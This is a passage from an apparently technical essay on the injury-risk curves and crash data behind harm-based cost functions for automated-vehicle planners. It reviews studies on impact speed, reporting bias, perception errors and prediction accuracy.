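A 10 per cent risk isn't safe in the ordinary sense, since it means one person in ten is seriously hurt or killed. The Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025), a British review, explains that there is no common definition of a life-changing injury and no way to identify the speed at which the risk is exactly zero. A risk curve is also least reliable at its lower end, where few people in the sample were badly hurt. Someone setting a speed limit can choose a threshold higher up the curve, but a planner has to use the lower end because many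 of the collisions it must consider in ordinary driving would be slow.

Lübbe and colleagues measured how well such curves distinguish people who will be badly hurt from people who won't. They used the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen injured person than to an uninjured one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Their averages ranged from 0.66 to 0.94, depending on the road user and the injury severity. At 0.66, the model would give the uninjured person the higher risk in about a third of such pairs.

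The largest sample of cyclists is in *Bridging the gap*, another Waymo study, by Schubert, Campolettano and colleagues. It covers 6,576 cyclists hit by passenger vehicles in Germany between 1999 and 2022. Earlier curves mostly covered impacts with the front of a car. Schubert and colleagues wanted a curve that worked for most directions of impact, so they combined the speeds of the car and the cyclist into a single "effective collision speed", which also allows for friction when the two scrape past each other. This is useful to a planner deciding how closely to overtake a cyclist, because the most likely contact is with the side of the car.

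*Injury risk curves to guide safe speed limits on Swedish roads* (Lubbe, Jeppsson and colleagues, 2024) has the most detailed German figures for people in cars. Its sample is 2,235 belted front-seat occupants aged 13 or over, in cars that had done well in crash tests or were fairly new. The table gives the impact speeds at which the risk reaches 10 or 50 per cent.

| Type of crash | 10% moderate or worse | 50% moderate or worse | 10% serious or worse |
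|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on with a car | 25 km/h | 95 km/h | 75 km/h |
| Frontal with an object | 20 km/h | 100 km/h | 70 km/h |
| Side, occupant on the struck side | 45 km/h | 70 km/h | 70 km/h |
| Side, occupant on the other side | 55 km/h | 80 km/h | 75 km/h |

In the head-on row, the speed is that of each car, so 75 km/h means a closing speed of about 150. In the side rows, it is the speed of the striking car. The risk to someone on the struck side rises from 10 to 50 per cent as speed increases by 25 km/h, while the same rise in a head-on crash takes an increase of 70 km/h. A car has a long crumple zone in front of its occupants but only a door beside them. Campolettano and colleagues found a similar gap. In their results, the risk of serious injury reached 10 per cent at a closing speed about a quarter lower on the struck side than in a frontal crash.

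Studies differ considerably on the speed at which a head-on crash carries a 10 per cent risk of serious injury. Their estimates imply about 50 km/h for each car in Campolettano and colleagues, 56 km/h in the 2022 German study and 75 km/h in the 2024 one. This is partly because the 2024 study covers only belted people in good cars and adds an estimate of the uninjured people whom crash records leave out. The difference is large for a cost function, since at 60 km/h each, the occupants' risk is above 10 per cent on only two of the three estimates.

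A planner that uses a curve based on closing speed also can't distinguish between the two drivers in the head-on example. Both have a closing speed of 100 km/h, so the curve gives them the same risk, although one has a delta-v of 62.5 km/h and the other 37.5 km/h. Curves based on delta-v would give them different risks. Lubbe and colleagues fitted those as well, and the curves were steep with narrow margins of error, which suggests that delta-v is a good predictor. They used impact speed for their main results because that is what a speed limit can control.

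### Age, vehicle fronts and seat belts

Older people are injured more easily. In Monfort and Mueller's formula, each additional ten years of age raises a pedestrian's odds of a serious or worse injury (the probability of such an injury divided by the probability of avoiding it) by about a third. If an average vehicle hits a 20-year-old at 40 km/h, the risk is about 20 per cent. For a 75-year-old, it is about 56 per cent. The 20-year-old would reach that risk at about 57 km/h. Schubert and colleagues also found that elderly cyclists had the highest risk of serious injury, and that young children had a slightly higher risk than young adults.

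Age also affects the risk of injury for people inside cars. Lubbe and colleagues quote American results for head-on crashes, in which the risk of a moderate or worse injury reaches 50 per cent at 62 km/h for people over 65 and at 82 km/h for younger people. Given the margin of error, the risk for the younger group at 82 km/h could be anywhere from 19 to 81 per cent. Whether a planner may use someone's age is a moral question, but a planner that applies the average risk curve to everyone will underestimate the harm to an old person in its path.

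That objection does not apply to the shape of the striking vehicle. In Monfort and Mueller's sample, the front edge of the hood is about 75 cm above the ground on the median passenger car and 109 cm on the median pickup. The pickup's hood edge is higher than most people's hips, so it hits the torso directly. The difference in injury risk between the two vehicles is small at low speed but large at higher speed.

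| Impact speed | Serious or worse, passenger car | Serious or worse, pickup |
|---|---|---|
| 24 km/h | 9.4% | 10.8% |
| 56 km/h | 51.8% | 90.5% |

This helps a designer because the ego vehicle's height is known in advance. The same cost function will then make a pickup brake for pedestrians more readily than a small car would, since slowing from 56 to 24 km/h prevents more harm when the vehicle is a pickup. A carmaker that uses, for a pickup, a curve derived from German cars will underestimate the danger the pickup poses to pedestrians.

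The evidence from only 202 crashes is thin, and the interaction between height and speed was barely statistically significant, but larger studies also link higher front ends to a greater risk of death. *Do sports utility vehicles and light truck vehicles cause more severe injuries* (Robinson, 2025) cites studies in which a front end 10 cm higher raised the odds of death by 22 per cent for American pedestrians and by 27 per cent for vulnerable road users in Belgium. The effect of a larger vehicle is especially strong for children. UKROEd, which oversees retraining courses for British drivers, summarises an analysis of more than 680,000 collisions, which found that a child hit by an SUV or other light truck was 82 per cent more likely to be killed than one hit by a passenger car.

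Not wearing a seat belt substantially increases the risk to people in cars, so Lubbe and colleagues left unbelted people out of their sample. NHTSA has long estimated that a lap and shoulder belt reduces the risk of death in the front seat of a car by 45 per cent, which means an unbelted person's risk is about 1.8 times that of a belted person. The ego vehicle can check whether its own occupants are belted, but it will usually have to assume average belt use for the people in an oncoming car.

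### Averaging over an uncertain collision

So far the impact speed has been a single known number, but in practice the planner has a range of possible speeds. It has to work out the harm at each speed and then average the results, rather than work out the harm at the average speed. Suppose a car may hit a pedestrian at either 20 or 60 km/h, with equal probability. The average speed is 40 km/h, where the first table gives a 2.6 per cent risk of death. The average of the risks at the two speeds is 12 per cent, more than four times as high, because the risk curve is much steeper at the upper end.

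The same is true of where the vehicles touch and at what angle. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, published a method in January 2026 that averages over all of these. They define the risk as

$$R=\int s(\theta,v_e,v_o)\;p(x,y,\theta,v_o)\;dx\,dy\,d\theta\,dv_o$$

The other road user has a position (x, y) relative to the ego vehicle, a heading θ and a speed v_o, all uncertain. The ego vehicle's speed v_e is known. p is the probability density of each combination, and s is the severity of the collision. The integral adds up severity times probability over every combination in which the two road users overlap.

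Finding those combinations is slow if the vehicles are modelled as rectangles, so Tolksdorf and colleagues cover each vehicle with a row of overlapping circles, for example at the front, middle and rear. Two circles overlap when the distance between their centres is less than the sum of their radii, which a computer can check quickly. For each possible position of the other vehicle, the method finds the range of headings at which each pair of circles overlaps.

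Each pair of circles has its own severity function. For instance, an overlap between the other car's front circle and the ego vehicle's middle circle represents a blow to the doors, which designers can treat as worse than a blow to the rear. When several pairs overlap at once, the method averages their severities, then weights the result by the probability of each heading, speed and position.

The circles stick out slightly beyond the vehicle's real outline, so the method never underestimates the probability of a collision as long as its other assumptions hold. This is a sensible precaution when the alternative is an empty road, but it can distort a choice between two people, because the planner may overestimate the risk to one by more than the risk to the other. The example also assumes that errors in position, heading and speed are independent, which is doubtful for a turning car, since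 its heading partly determines where it will be.

One estimate with three circles per vehicle took 0.43 milliseconds on a notebook computer, barely longer than calculating the collision probability alone. Tolksdorf and colleagues conclude that this is fast enough for real-time planning. That seems right for an optimiser that tries only a few paths, but a planner that compares 100 paths at 20 moments each, with five road users nearby, would need 10,000 estimates, which would take more than four seconds on the same machine.

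The severity function in their example is based on kinetic energy, not observed injuries. It multiplies an energy term by a hand-set weight: 20 when the front of one vehicle hits the middle of another, 5 when two fronts collide, and 1 otherwise. In their simulation of a car hitting the stationary ego vehicle at 50 km/h, the risk score peaked at 121,000 for a hit on the driver's door, 107,000 for one near the front and 69,000 for one near the rear. This ranking is plausible, but it largely reflects the chosen weights and isn't evidence about injuries.

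Some of the energy terms are also odd. In one test, the ego vehicle drives at 15 metres per second and the other car at 5. When two bodies collide and move off together, the energy that deforms them is proportional to the square of the closing speed, which is 400 if the cars meet head-on and 100 if one runs into the other from behind. Tolksdorf and colleagues add the two squared speeds in the first case and subtract them in the second, which gives 250 and 200. Before the weights are applied, a head-on crash is therefore only slightly worse than a rear-end one, when it should be four times as bad.

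Energy predicts harm even less well when a pedestrian is involved. Their formula multiplies the squared speed by a term that depends on the two masses, and this term is about ten times as large for two 1,500 kg cars as for one such car and an 80 kg pedestrian. With equal weights, a planner would score hitting a stationary car at 40 km/h as about ten times worse than hitting a pedestrian at that speed. Designers could correct this by changing the weights, but the weights would then have to account for differences in injury risk, which an injury curve is meant to estimate.

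It would be better to put injury curves directly into the method, one for each person, and Tolksdorf and colleagues explicitly allow for better severity functions. The drawback is longer computing time. They can solve the integral over speed by hand when they use kinetic energy, but a computer may have to approximate it if they use a logistic curve.

### Harm that the curves miss

After a car hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian usually hits the ground, and Engineers Ireland's *Pedestrian injury biomechanics crash safety and device design* attributes significant injuries to that second impact, especially in children. An injury curve includes these injuries, because medical records cover a victim's injuries whatever caused them, but only as an average over all the crashes in the sample. The curve therefore gives the same risk for two paths with the same impact speed, even if one would throw a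 cyclist onto grass and the other into the next lane of traffic.

Being run over is a similar case. Monfort and Mueller note that tall vehicles tend to throw a pedestrian forwards into the vehicle's path, while a low car tends to roll them up onto its hood. Whether the vehicle then runs over the person depends partly on how hard it keeps braking, which the planner controls. If the injury curve uses only the first impact speed, braking after the impact doesn't change the planner's estimate of harm. For people in cars, Lubbe and colleagues excluded every crash with a rollover, so a planner that uses their curves needs another source to estimate the harm of forcing a car off an embankment.

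The curves are also of little use for predicting how someone will live afterwards, because injuries that heal and injuries that don't can have the same medical grade. Lubbe and colleagues mention an alternative road safety target of preventing injuries that leave at least 1 per cent permanent medical disability. Curves for that level of disability would suit a cost function better than the usual ones if the designers want to count years of reduced health.

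The curves don't include psychological harm. A person who leaves a crash physically unhurt counts as uninjured, even if they can't bring themselves to drive again. The passengers of a car that has killed a pedestrian also have practically zero injury risk in the harm model, because the car's delta-v is only 2 km/h.

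## What crash records can and cannot tell a harm model

Researchers fit injury curves to recorded crashes, so anything missing from the records can distort the curve. No single database contains all the data they need, which includes the speed and angle of each impact, the masses of both parties, the injury to each person, and records of people who were not injured. Uninjured people must be counted because risk is the number of people injured divided by the total number who went through the same kind of impact.

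### What each database contains

American police reported an estimated 6.1 million crashes in 2023, which killed 40,901 people and injured about 2.4 million, according to NHTSA's *Summary of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes* (2025). Two federal databases draw on such reports. The Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS) is a census of fatal crashes since 1975. It covers the type of crash, vehicle and road, as well as the driver's characteristics, according to IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024*. The Crash Report Sampling System (CRSS) is a national sample of police reports on crashes of every severity.

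An officer who arrives after a crash can note the damage but can't see how fast anyone was going. NHTSA therefore also runs the Crash Investigation Sampling System (CISS), whose technicians measure the scene, inspect the vehicles and collect medical descriptions of the injuries. GIDAS, the German study from the last section, collects similar data around Hanover and Dresden, and its teams arrive while skid marks are still visible. Hospital files describe injuries best but contain almost nothing about the crash.

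| Source | Crashes covered | Impact speed or delta-v | Injury to each person | Uninjured people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARS | Fatal | No | Police code | Only if someone else died |
| CRSS | Sample of police reports | No | Police code | Yes, if police filed a report |
| CISS | Sample with a towed passenger vehicle | Reconstructed or from the car's recorder | Medical grade | Only if a vehicle needed towing |
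| GIDAS | Sample with an injury | Reconstructed | Medical grade | Only if someone else was hurt |
| Hospital files | Patients | No | Diagnosis | No |

The mass of a car is the easiest item to obtain, since a researcher can look it up from the make and model. Data on uninjured people are the hardest to obtain. For example, if a car bumps a cyclist at 8 km/h and both the driver and the cyclist continue unhurt, the event will probably not appear in any of these databases.

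Researchers sometimes link police reports to hospital files by matching details such as the date, the place and the victim's age. The linked record has a medical diagnosis alongside the police account of the crash, but it still has no impact speed.

CISS is mainly useful for studying harm to people in cars. A car that badly hurts a pedestrian can often drive away, so the crash may not meet CISS's towing requirement. Researchers have relied heavily on GIDAS to study harm to pedestrians and cyclists, as the curves in the last section show.

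These databases mostly cover public roads. NHTSA separately counts crashes in places such as driveways and car parks. Its *Non-Traffic Surveillance* (2018) estimates that these crashes caused about 2,125 deaths and 95,000 injuries in 2015. Pedestrians, cyclists and others outside vehicles made up 39 per cent of those killed, so a planner that parks the car needs these data too.

### Where the impact speed comes from

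Many modern cars have a recorder that saves the speed just before a crash. It typically saves this only if the crash changes the car's velocity by at least about 8 km/h. Hitting a pedestrian may change it by only 2 km/h, so investigators usually have to reconstruct the speed in pedestrian crashes.

Rosén and Sander (2012), in *Influence of impact speed estimation errors on pedestrian fatality risk curves*, examined how large the resulting errors are in GIDAS. In about 85 per cent of its pedestrian cases, investigators work backwards from braking. They measure the distance d that the car travelled between hitting the person and stopping, estimate its deceleration a, and calculate the impact speed:

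$$v=\sqrt{2ad}$$

A car that braked at 7 metres per second squared and stopped after 14 metres was going at 14 metres per second, or about 50 km/h. If the road was more slippery than the investigators assumed and the true deceleration was 5.6, the car was going at 45 km/h. Because the calculated speed depends on the square root of the deceleration, a 20 per cent error in the deceleration leads to an error of only about 10 per cent in the speed.

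Rosén and Sander allow for errors in both quantities and estimate that the error in reconstructed speed has a standard deviation of about 15 per cent of the true speed. At a true speed of 50 km/h, about a third of reconstructions would then be wrong by more than 7.5 km/h. Investigators have to rely mainly on witnesses in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, often crashes with minor injuries where someone has cleared the scene before the team arrives.

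Random errors in recorded impact speeds flatten the risk curve. Some of the people in the 30 km/h group were really hit at 40, which makes 30 km/h look more dangerous than it is, while slower impacts in the 60 km/h group make that speed look safer. To estimate the effect, Rosén and Sander added more random error to the recorded speeds, observed how the curve changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. They found that some random error changes the curve fairly little. A systematic error would be worse, because it would move the whole curve sideways.

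### Crashes that nobody reports

NHTSA's *National Telephone Survey of Reported and Unreported Motor Vehicle Crashes* (2015) asked 32,734 people about crashes in the previous twelve months and identified 2,299, of which 697 had not been reported to the police. After weighting, about 30 per cent of crashes were unreported, compared with 47 per cent in a 1981 survey. The true share may be higher, because nobody checked whether police reports existed for the crashes that people said had been reported. When researchers did this check in 1981, they couldn't find about half of the reports.

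*The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023) combined the survey with other sources, including insurance claims. Its estimates show that reporting depends strongly on the crash's outcome.

| Outcome | Share missing from police reports |
|---|---|
| Crash with vehicle damage only | 59.7% |
| Uninjured person in an injury crash | 48.1% |
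| Minor injury | 33.9% |
| Moderate injury | 27.2% |
| Serious injury | 6.3% |
| Severe or critical injury, or death | 0% |

Some crashes are missing from the records because the state didn't require a report. Arizona requires one when the damage reaches $300, Hawaii and Vermont only when it reaches $3,000, and Pennsylvania only when a vehicle needs towing.

A simple example shows what this does to a risk estimate. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 crashes injure someone, and police reports cover 90 per cent of those but only 50 per cent of the rest. The share of recorded crashes with an injury is

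$$\frac{0.9\times 100}{0.9\times 100+0.5\times 900}=\frac{90}{540}\approx 16.7\%$$

The true share is 10 per cent, so the estimate is two thirds too high even if every report is accurate. Blincoe and colleagues' national figures contain a similar gap. About 3.6 per cent of the people whom police recorded in injury crashes had a serious or worse injury, but the share falls to 2.3 per cent when the estimated unreported people are included.

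In the example, the true odds of injury are 1 to 9, but the odds in the records are 1 to 5. The recorded odds are 1.8 times the true odds because 1.8 is the ratio of the two reporting rates. If that ratio is the same at every speed, a logistic injury curve fitted to the records will have the right steepness but be shifted towards lower speeds. With the invented coefficients of the last section, the shift would be about 6 km/h. In practice, slow impacts do less damage and probably go unreported more often, so the steepness is likely to be wrong as well.

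The bias probably inflates some people's risk more than others', which makes it more harmful in a dilemma. In the telephone survey, 10 per cent of injured drivers' crashes went unreported, compared with 49 per cent of injured pedestrians'. The second figure comes from only 53 pedestrians, and its margin of error runs from 30 to 68 per cent, but Blincoe and colleagues also found far more injured pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists in hospital files than in estimates from police reports. If most of the pedestrians missing from police records had slight injuries, an uncorrected harm model would exaggerate the severity of a pedestrian collision more than that of a car crash, and the planner would swerve towards oncoming cars too readily.

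### How over-sampling deaths inflated the pedestrian curves

Researchers can create the same bias when they choose which crashes to study. To get enough fatal cases, which are rare but well documented, they may collect nearly all of them and only some of the others. *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality* (Hussain, Feng and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. If 10 in 100 pedestrians hit by vehicles die nationally, but a study's sample has 3 deaths among 20, the risk in the sample is 15 per cent instead of 10.

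Weighting the cases corrects this. Each death in this sample stands for 10/3, or about 3.3, national deaths, and each survivor for 90/17, or about 5.3, national survivors. The weighted sample gives the correct 10 per cent.

Early researchers didn't do this. Rosén, Stigson and Sander (2011), in *Literature review of pedestrian fatality risk*, found that every paper written before 2000 had used data with a large bias towards severe and fatal injuries. Older studies put a pedestrian's risk of death at 50 km/h between 40 and 90 per cent. In 2009, Rosén and Sander weighted 490 GIDAS cases, including 36 deaths, to match German national statistics, and the risk came out at around 10 per cent. Their curve for adults hit by the front of a passenger car, with the speed v in km/h, is

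$$P(v)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,6.9-0.090v}}$$

The second column below shows the results of this formula. The third shows what researchers would have found if each death had been ten times as likely as each survival to enter the sample, a factor chosen only for illustration. The last gives the average that Hussain and colleagues calculated from 15 studies.

| Impact speed | Weighted German curve | Deaths over-sampled tenfold | Average of 15 studies |
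|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 1.5% | 13% | 5% |
| 50 km/h | 8% | 48% | 29% |
| 60 km/h | 18% | 69% | just over 50% |
| 80 km/h | 57% | 93% | 90% |

The inflated curve also understates the benefit of braking at high speed. Slowing from 80 to 60 km/h cuts the risk of death by 39 percentage points on the weighted curve but by only 24 on the inflated one.

Hussain and colleagues' average risks of death are probably too high, because only four of their 15 studies of deaths used weights to correct for over-sampling. They doubt that weighting matters much, since weighted and unweighted studies gave similar results. But they compared how much each extra km/h raises the odds of death, and over-sampling deaths mainly raises the odds by a similar proportion at every speed, so their comparison could hardly have detected it. At the 2025 value of a death, the difference between an 8 and a 29 per cent risk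 of death at 50 km/h comes to almost $3 million per collision.

A better objection to weighting crash samples to match national statistics is that those statistics don't include impact speeds. Weights can give a sample the right share of deaths, but nobody can check whether those deaths happened at typical speeds.

*Pedestrian fatality and impact speed squared* (Martin and Wu, 2018) avoided a small, selected sample by using all of France's fatal crashes in 2011 and one in twenty of its other injury crashes, with weights to account for the mild injuries that police miss. However, Hussain and colleagues excluded the study because impact speed was unknown in most cases and had to be inferred.

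Old estimates are also still in use. The Federal Highway Administration has repeated a 1994 estimate that a pedestrian's risk of death is 45 per cent when struck at 30 mph (48 km/h) and 85 per cent at 40 mph (64 km/h). An engineer who based a risk curve on these figures would overestimate the risk several times over.

### Police codes and medical diagnoses

Even when police report a crash, they often misjudge the injuries, partly because an ambulance may have taken the victim away before the police arrive. Blincoe and colleagues compare police injury codes with medical grades of severity for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. About 26 per cent of the people police coded as uninjured had injuries. Of those police coded A, for an "incapacitating" injury, 32 per cent had only a minor injury, 31 per cent had a moderate one, and 36 per cent had a serious or worse one.

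Suppose police record 1,000 injured pedestrians, 100 with code A, 400 with code B and 500 with code C. By these proportions, about 80 have serious or fatal injuries: 36 coded A, 26 coded B and 18 coded C. Fewer than half of those 80 people are coded A, even though the total number coded A looks like a tolerable estimate of how many people were seriously or fatally injured.

The conversion tables used to price police codes correct such totals, but they can't identify which people with code A were seriously hurt. A curve fitted to the codes will therefore mix up serious and slight cases at every speed, which usually makes speed look less important than it is. The data behind this comparison are also old, dating from 1982 to 1986. Blincoe and colleagues kept them because CISS couldn't supply newer data for people outside cars. They argue that such people are as vulnerable as ever, but officers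 may now use the codes differently.

### Too few cases

A harm model needs separate risk estimates for different people, speeds, angles and vehicles, but dividing crash records this finely soon leaves too few cases in each group. If we divide Rosén and Sander's 490 pedestrians into five speed bands, three age groups and three vehicle shapes, we get 45 groups with an average of 11 people and less than one death in each. Even 20 cases would be too few to estimate a rare risk precisely. If none of 20 people hit at a certain speed died, the true risk of death could still be almost 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

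*Parameters influencing pedestrian injury and severity*, a review from Coventry University, mentions around 3,500 variables in collision databases that can affect the outcome, too many to sort crashes by. A logistic curve avoids the need to sort them by assuming a pattern, for example that ten extra years of age multiply the odds of injury by the same amount at every speed. Evidence from one group can then inform the estimate for another, so researchers can fit a usable curve to a few hundred cases. Kong and Yang (2010), in *Logistic regression analysis of pedestrian casualty risk in passenger vehicle collisions*, fitted curves to just 104 cases from Changsha, China. But where there are few data, such as for a child hit by the corner of a van, the estimate depends mostly on the assumed pattern.

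Combining studies adds less information than the total number of cases suggests. Hussain and colleagues reviewed 15 studies of deaths covering 36,138 pedestrians, but about 90 per cent of those pedestrians come from one Japanese study based on official reports rather than investigations at the scene. Six of the 20 studies in their full analysis use GIDAS, so some pedestrians may appear more than once.

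### What another manoeuvre would have done

A crash record describes the manoeuvre the driver made, but the planner has to compare several manoeuvres, at most one of which will happen. Crash records can be misleading about the others.

In a hypothetical set of 200 collisions with pedestrians, the driver swerved in 100 and only braked in the other 100. Drivers swerved mostly when they were going fast, so 80 of the swerving cars hit the pedestrian at 60 km/h and 20 at 30 km/h, while 20 of the braking cars did so at 60 km/h and 80 at 30 km/h. On the weighted German curve, about 15 per cent of the pedestrians hit by swerving cars die, against 5 per cent of those hit by braking cars. Swerving therefore looks three times as deadly, even though the example assumes that it makes no difference to the risk of death at any given speed.

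Impact speed confounds comparisons between manoeuvres because it affects the outcome and is also associated with the manoeuvre. Researchers can remove this confounding by comparing collisions at the same speed, if the records include it. They can't adjust for factors nobody recorded, such as whether the driver was drunk or how quickly an ambulance came. Tefft (2013), in *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death*, adjusted an American risk curve for characteristics of the pedestrian and the vehicle, which is about as far as most data allow.

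Crash records also leave out drivers who swerved and hit nobody. If there were another 900 of them, swerving could be the best choice even if the collisions that do follow it are bad. A harm model doesn't have to correct for this, because the planner estimates the probability of a collision separately, but designers who try to learn that probability from crash records will get it wrong.

Reconstruction and simulation can fill part of this gap. Investigators use software such as PC-Crash to model how a car and a pedestrian moved before, during and after the impact. An engineer can rerun the simulation with earlier braking or a swerve and calculate the new impact speed. The result depends on assumptions about what the pedestrian would have done. Also, many of the published experiments linking impact speed to how far a body is thrown used the front shapes of older cars.

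Simulation also can't supply missing evidence about injuries. If the harm in each simulated collision comes from a curve based on 36 deaths, simulating a million collisions doesn't reduce the uncertainty about that curve.

### From human drivers to automated vehicles

An impact at 40 km/h should hurt a pedestrian about as much whether a person or software is driving, because the physics is the same. That makes injury curves much easier to transfer to automated vehicles than crash rates, which depend directly on how the vehicle drives.

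Still, the vehicles and people being modelled differ from those in the records. Tefft's curve is based on American crashes from 1994 to 1998. Hussain and colleagues found that speed had a slightly weaker effect on the odds of death when they considered only studies published since 2010, and they suggest that better car fronts and emergency care may be responsible. The most detailed German curves for people in cars cover belted front-seat occupants, but passengers in a driverless taxi often sit in the back. An automated vehicle may also brake before impacts in which many human drivers wouldn't have reacted, and hard braking lowers the front of the car, which changes where it strikes a person.

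Records of automated-vehicle crashes would be the natural way to check such differences. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, under an order that it amended in June 2025. Its public files include the vehicle's speed before the crash, the areas of contact and the worst injury to anyone involved. A harm model needs the speed at impact and each person's injury, so these files are of limited use for fitting curves. Waymo also publishes crash figures, with estimates of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. Those figures help to judge how often its vehicles crash, but not how badly a given impact hurts someone.

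Under-reporting also complicates comparisons of crash rates, because automated fleets report minor contacts that a human driver might never mention. Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's *Automated Vehicle Crash Rate Comparison Using Naturalistic Data* (2016) had to account for unreported crashes when it compared Google's early self-driving cars with the national population.

This thorough reporting helps a harm model because it includes slow contacts that hurt nobody, which the older databases lack and which matter most at the lower end of the injury curves. An automated vehicle's log can also give the speed, angle and braking at the moment of contact, so nobody has to measure skid marks. But companies hold the logs, and the public files contain only summaries. If companies released the impact data for every contact, along with medical follow-up of the people involved, researchers could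 correct the lower end of the curves within a few years.

Collecting enough data on fatal injuries would take far longer. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, with about one death for every 78 million miles, and fewer than one in five of the dead are pedestrians. At those rates, a driverless fleet would have to cover more than 14 billion miles before its records contained 36 pedestrian deaths, the number on which Rosén and Sander's curve is based. Driverless fleets have driven only a small fraction of that so far, and the safer the vehicles are, the longer it will take. For fatal injuries, designers will have to keep using crashes that human drivers caused.

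## What the vehicle can know at the moment of choice

To get a probability from an injury curve, the planner must supply a speed, a mass and a type of road user for a collision that hasn't happened. Sensors measure some of these inputs, and software infers others, often by classifying the object and assuming the average for its class. A few can be neither measured nor inferred.

| Input | Availability | Where it comes from |
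|---|---|---|
| Position | Measured | Laser scanner, radar, cameras |
| Speed | Measured or inferred | Radar for motion towards or away from the car, successive positions for the rest |
| Heading | Inferred | Shape and recent movement, which help little with a standing pedestrian |
| Object class | Inferred | Trained software that gives each class a probability |
| Mass | Inferred | Average for the class and size, with the load unknown |
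| Posture | Inferred, unreliably | Camera images at short range |
| Number of occupants | Mostly unavailable | Reflections, darkness and seat backs hide people |
| Seat belts | Unavailable for other vehicles | Sensors in the ego vehicle's own seats |
| Age | Inferred, roughly | Height, which separates most children from adults |
| Helmet | Inferred at close range | Camera images in good light |

Current prediction software uses little more than the information in the first four rows. *MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, October 2026) presents a forecasting model whose inputs are a map and each road user's position, velocity, heading and category.

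A planner can replace some unknown inputs with an average and lose almost no accuracy. Expected harm rises in proportion to the number of people in the other car, so the US average of 1.52 per car is the right figure to use when that number is unknown. An average doesn't work for speed, because injury risk doesn't rise in a straight line with speed.

Even the ego vehicle's own motion is not fully known in advance. Tolksdorf and colleagues treat its position and speed as exact. This is reasonable for the present moment, but if the car brakes hard on a road of unknown slipperiness, its speed a second later is uncertain.

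### Missed cars and phantom cars

Detection software can miss real objects (false negatives) or report objects that aren't there (false positives). Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, looked for both errors in recordings of real traffic. In one recording, the software tracked an object that wasn't there, about 20 metres ahead, for 19 seconds. Braking for it would have slowed the vehicle by a total of about 26 km/h. In another, the software missed a real car in the vehicle's own lane for about 16 seconds. Avoiding that car would have required braking at up to 2.4 metres per second squared, about a quarter of what is possible in an emergency stop.

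Depending on the dataset and software, 65 to 93 per cent of errors fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues chose for a critical error. They tested research systems without a planner attached, so these rates don't carry over to commercial fleets. But the example of the missed car shows a weakness in the harm formula, which adds up harm only over the road users the software has found. If the software misses someone, the formula counts no harm to them, even on a path that would hit them.

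The software can also detect an object but misjudge what hitting it would do. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo hit a wooden utility pole in Phoenix while pulling over at low speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that together could lead to such a collision. Two were that the perception system had given the pole "a low damage score" and that the map showed no hard road edge in front of it. Waymo corrected the software and the maps for 672 vehicles.

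It can be hard to tell a wrong weight from a missed object. In July 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, didn't recognise the construction zone, or both.

### EPSM: scoring perception by the injuries it could cause

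Developers usually judge detection software by its recall (the share of real objects it finds), its precision (the share of its detections that are real) and the F1 score, which combines the two. All three count a missed car parked far away as heavily as a missed pedestrian in front of the bumper. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, proposed an alternative in December 2025 that weights each object by how urgently the vehicle needs to notice it and how badly a collision would hurt someone:

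$$W=C\times I,\qquad C=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,3(\text{TTC}-2.5)}}$$

The criticality C falls as the time to collision (TTC) increases, from about 0.99 at one second to 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at four. Similar formulas cover near misses and vehicles approaching from behind, and C takes the highest result. Pedestrians can change direction abruptly, so C is 1 for any pedestrian within the distance they could walk in four seconds, usually 5 or 6 metres.

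The severity I comes from injury curves like those described earlier. For pedestrians, the curve uses the car's speed and the person's age, and for people in vehicles it uses relative speed and the direction of impact. The final score gives the worst case 16 times the normal weight and the second worst four times. The metric then adds a score for lane detection, because missing a car in the next lane matters less if the ego vehicle reliably stays in its own.

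In one example, the software fails to detect a car approaching an intersection from the left. Over 28 frames, the object safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while F1 stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the software detects most of the other vehicles. Across 4,995 frames from 159 simulated accidents, recall averaged 95 per cent, but the object safety score averaged 0.70 and fell as low as 0.02. Gamerdinger and colleagues used statistical models of sensors instead of real detectors, so these results demonstrate the metric but are weak evidence of how well today's cars detect other vehicles.

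The severity scale is hard to reconcile with the prices in a harm-based cost function. A pedestrian's near-certain serious injury scores just under 0.8 and certain death scores 1, although the US government values a death at 9.5 serious injuries. Gamerdinger and colleagues also predict no harm to a pedestrian when the chance of serious injury is below half. On the curve they use, a 40-year-old hit at 30 km/h has a 34 per cent chance. (The score still rises with the probability in that range, so such a miss does count for something.)

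EPSM also requires the true position of every object, as does the metric it simplifies, which Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025) presented in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*. Developers can therefore use EPSM to choose between detectors, but a moving car can't use it to find out that it has just failed to detect a pedestrian.

### Where everyone will be in a few seconds

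Xu and colleagues tested their model on Argoverse 2, a collection of traffic scenes from six US cities. The model receives five seconds of movement and predicts the next six. Its single best prediction was off by an average of 4.1 metres at the end of those six seconds, more than twice the width of a car. When the model could make six predictions and only the closest counted, the error fell to 1.2 metres. In 13 per cent of cases, even the closest prediction was a miss, which *HiMAP* (2026), another study using the same data, defines as a final error of more than 2 metres. A planner can't know in advance which of the six predictions will be closest, so the 1.2-metre figure overstates the accuracy it can rely on.

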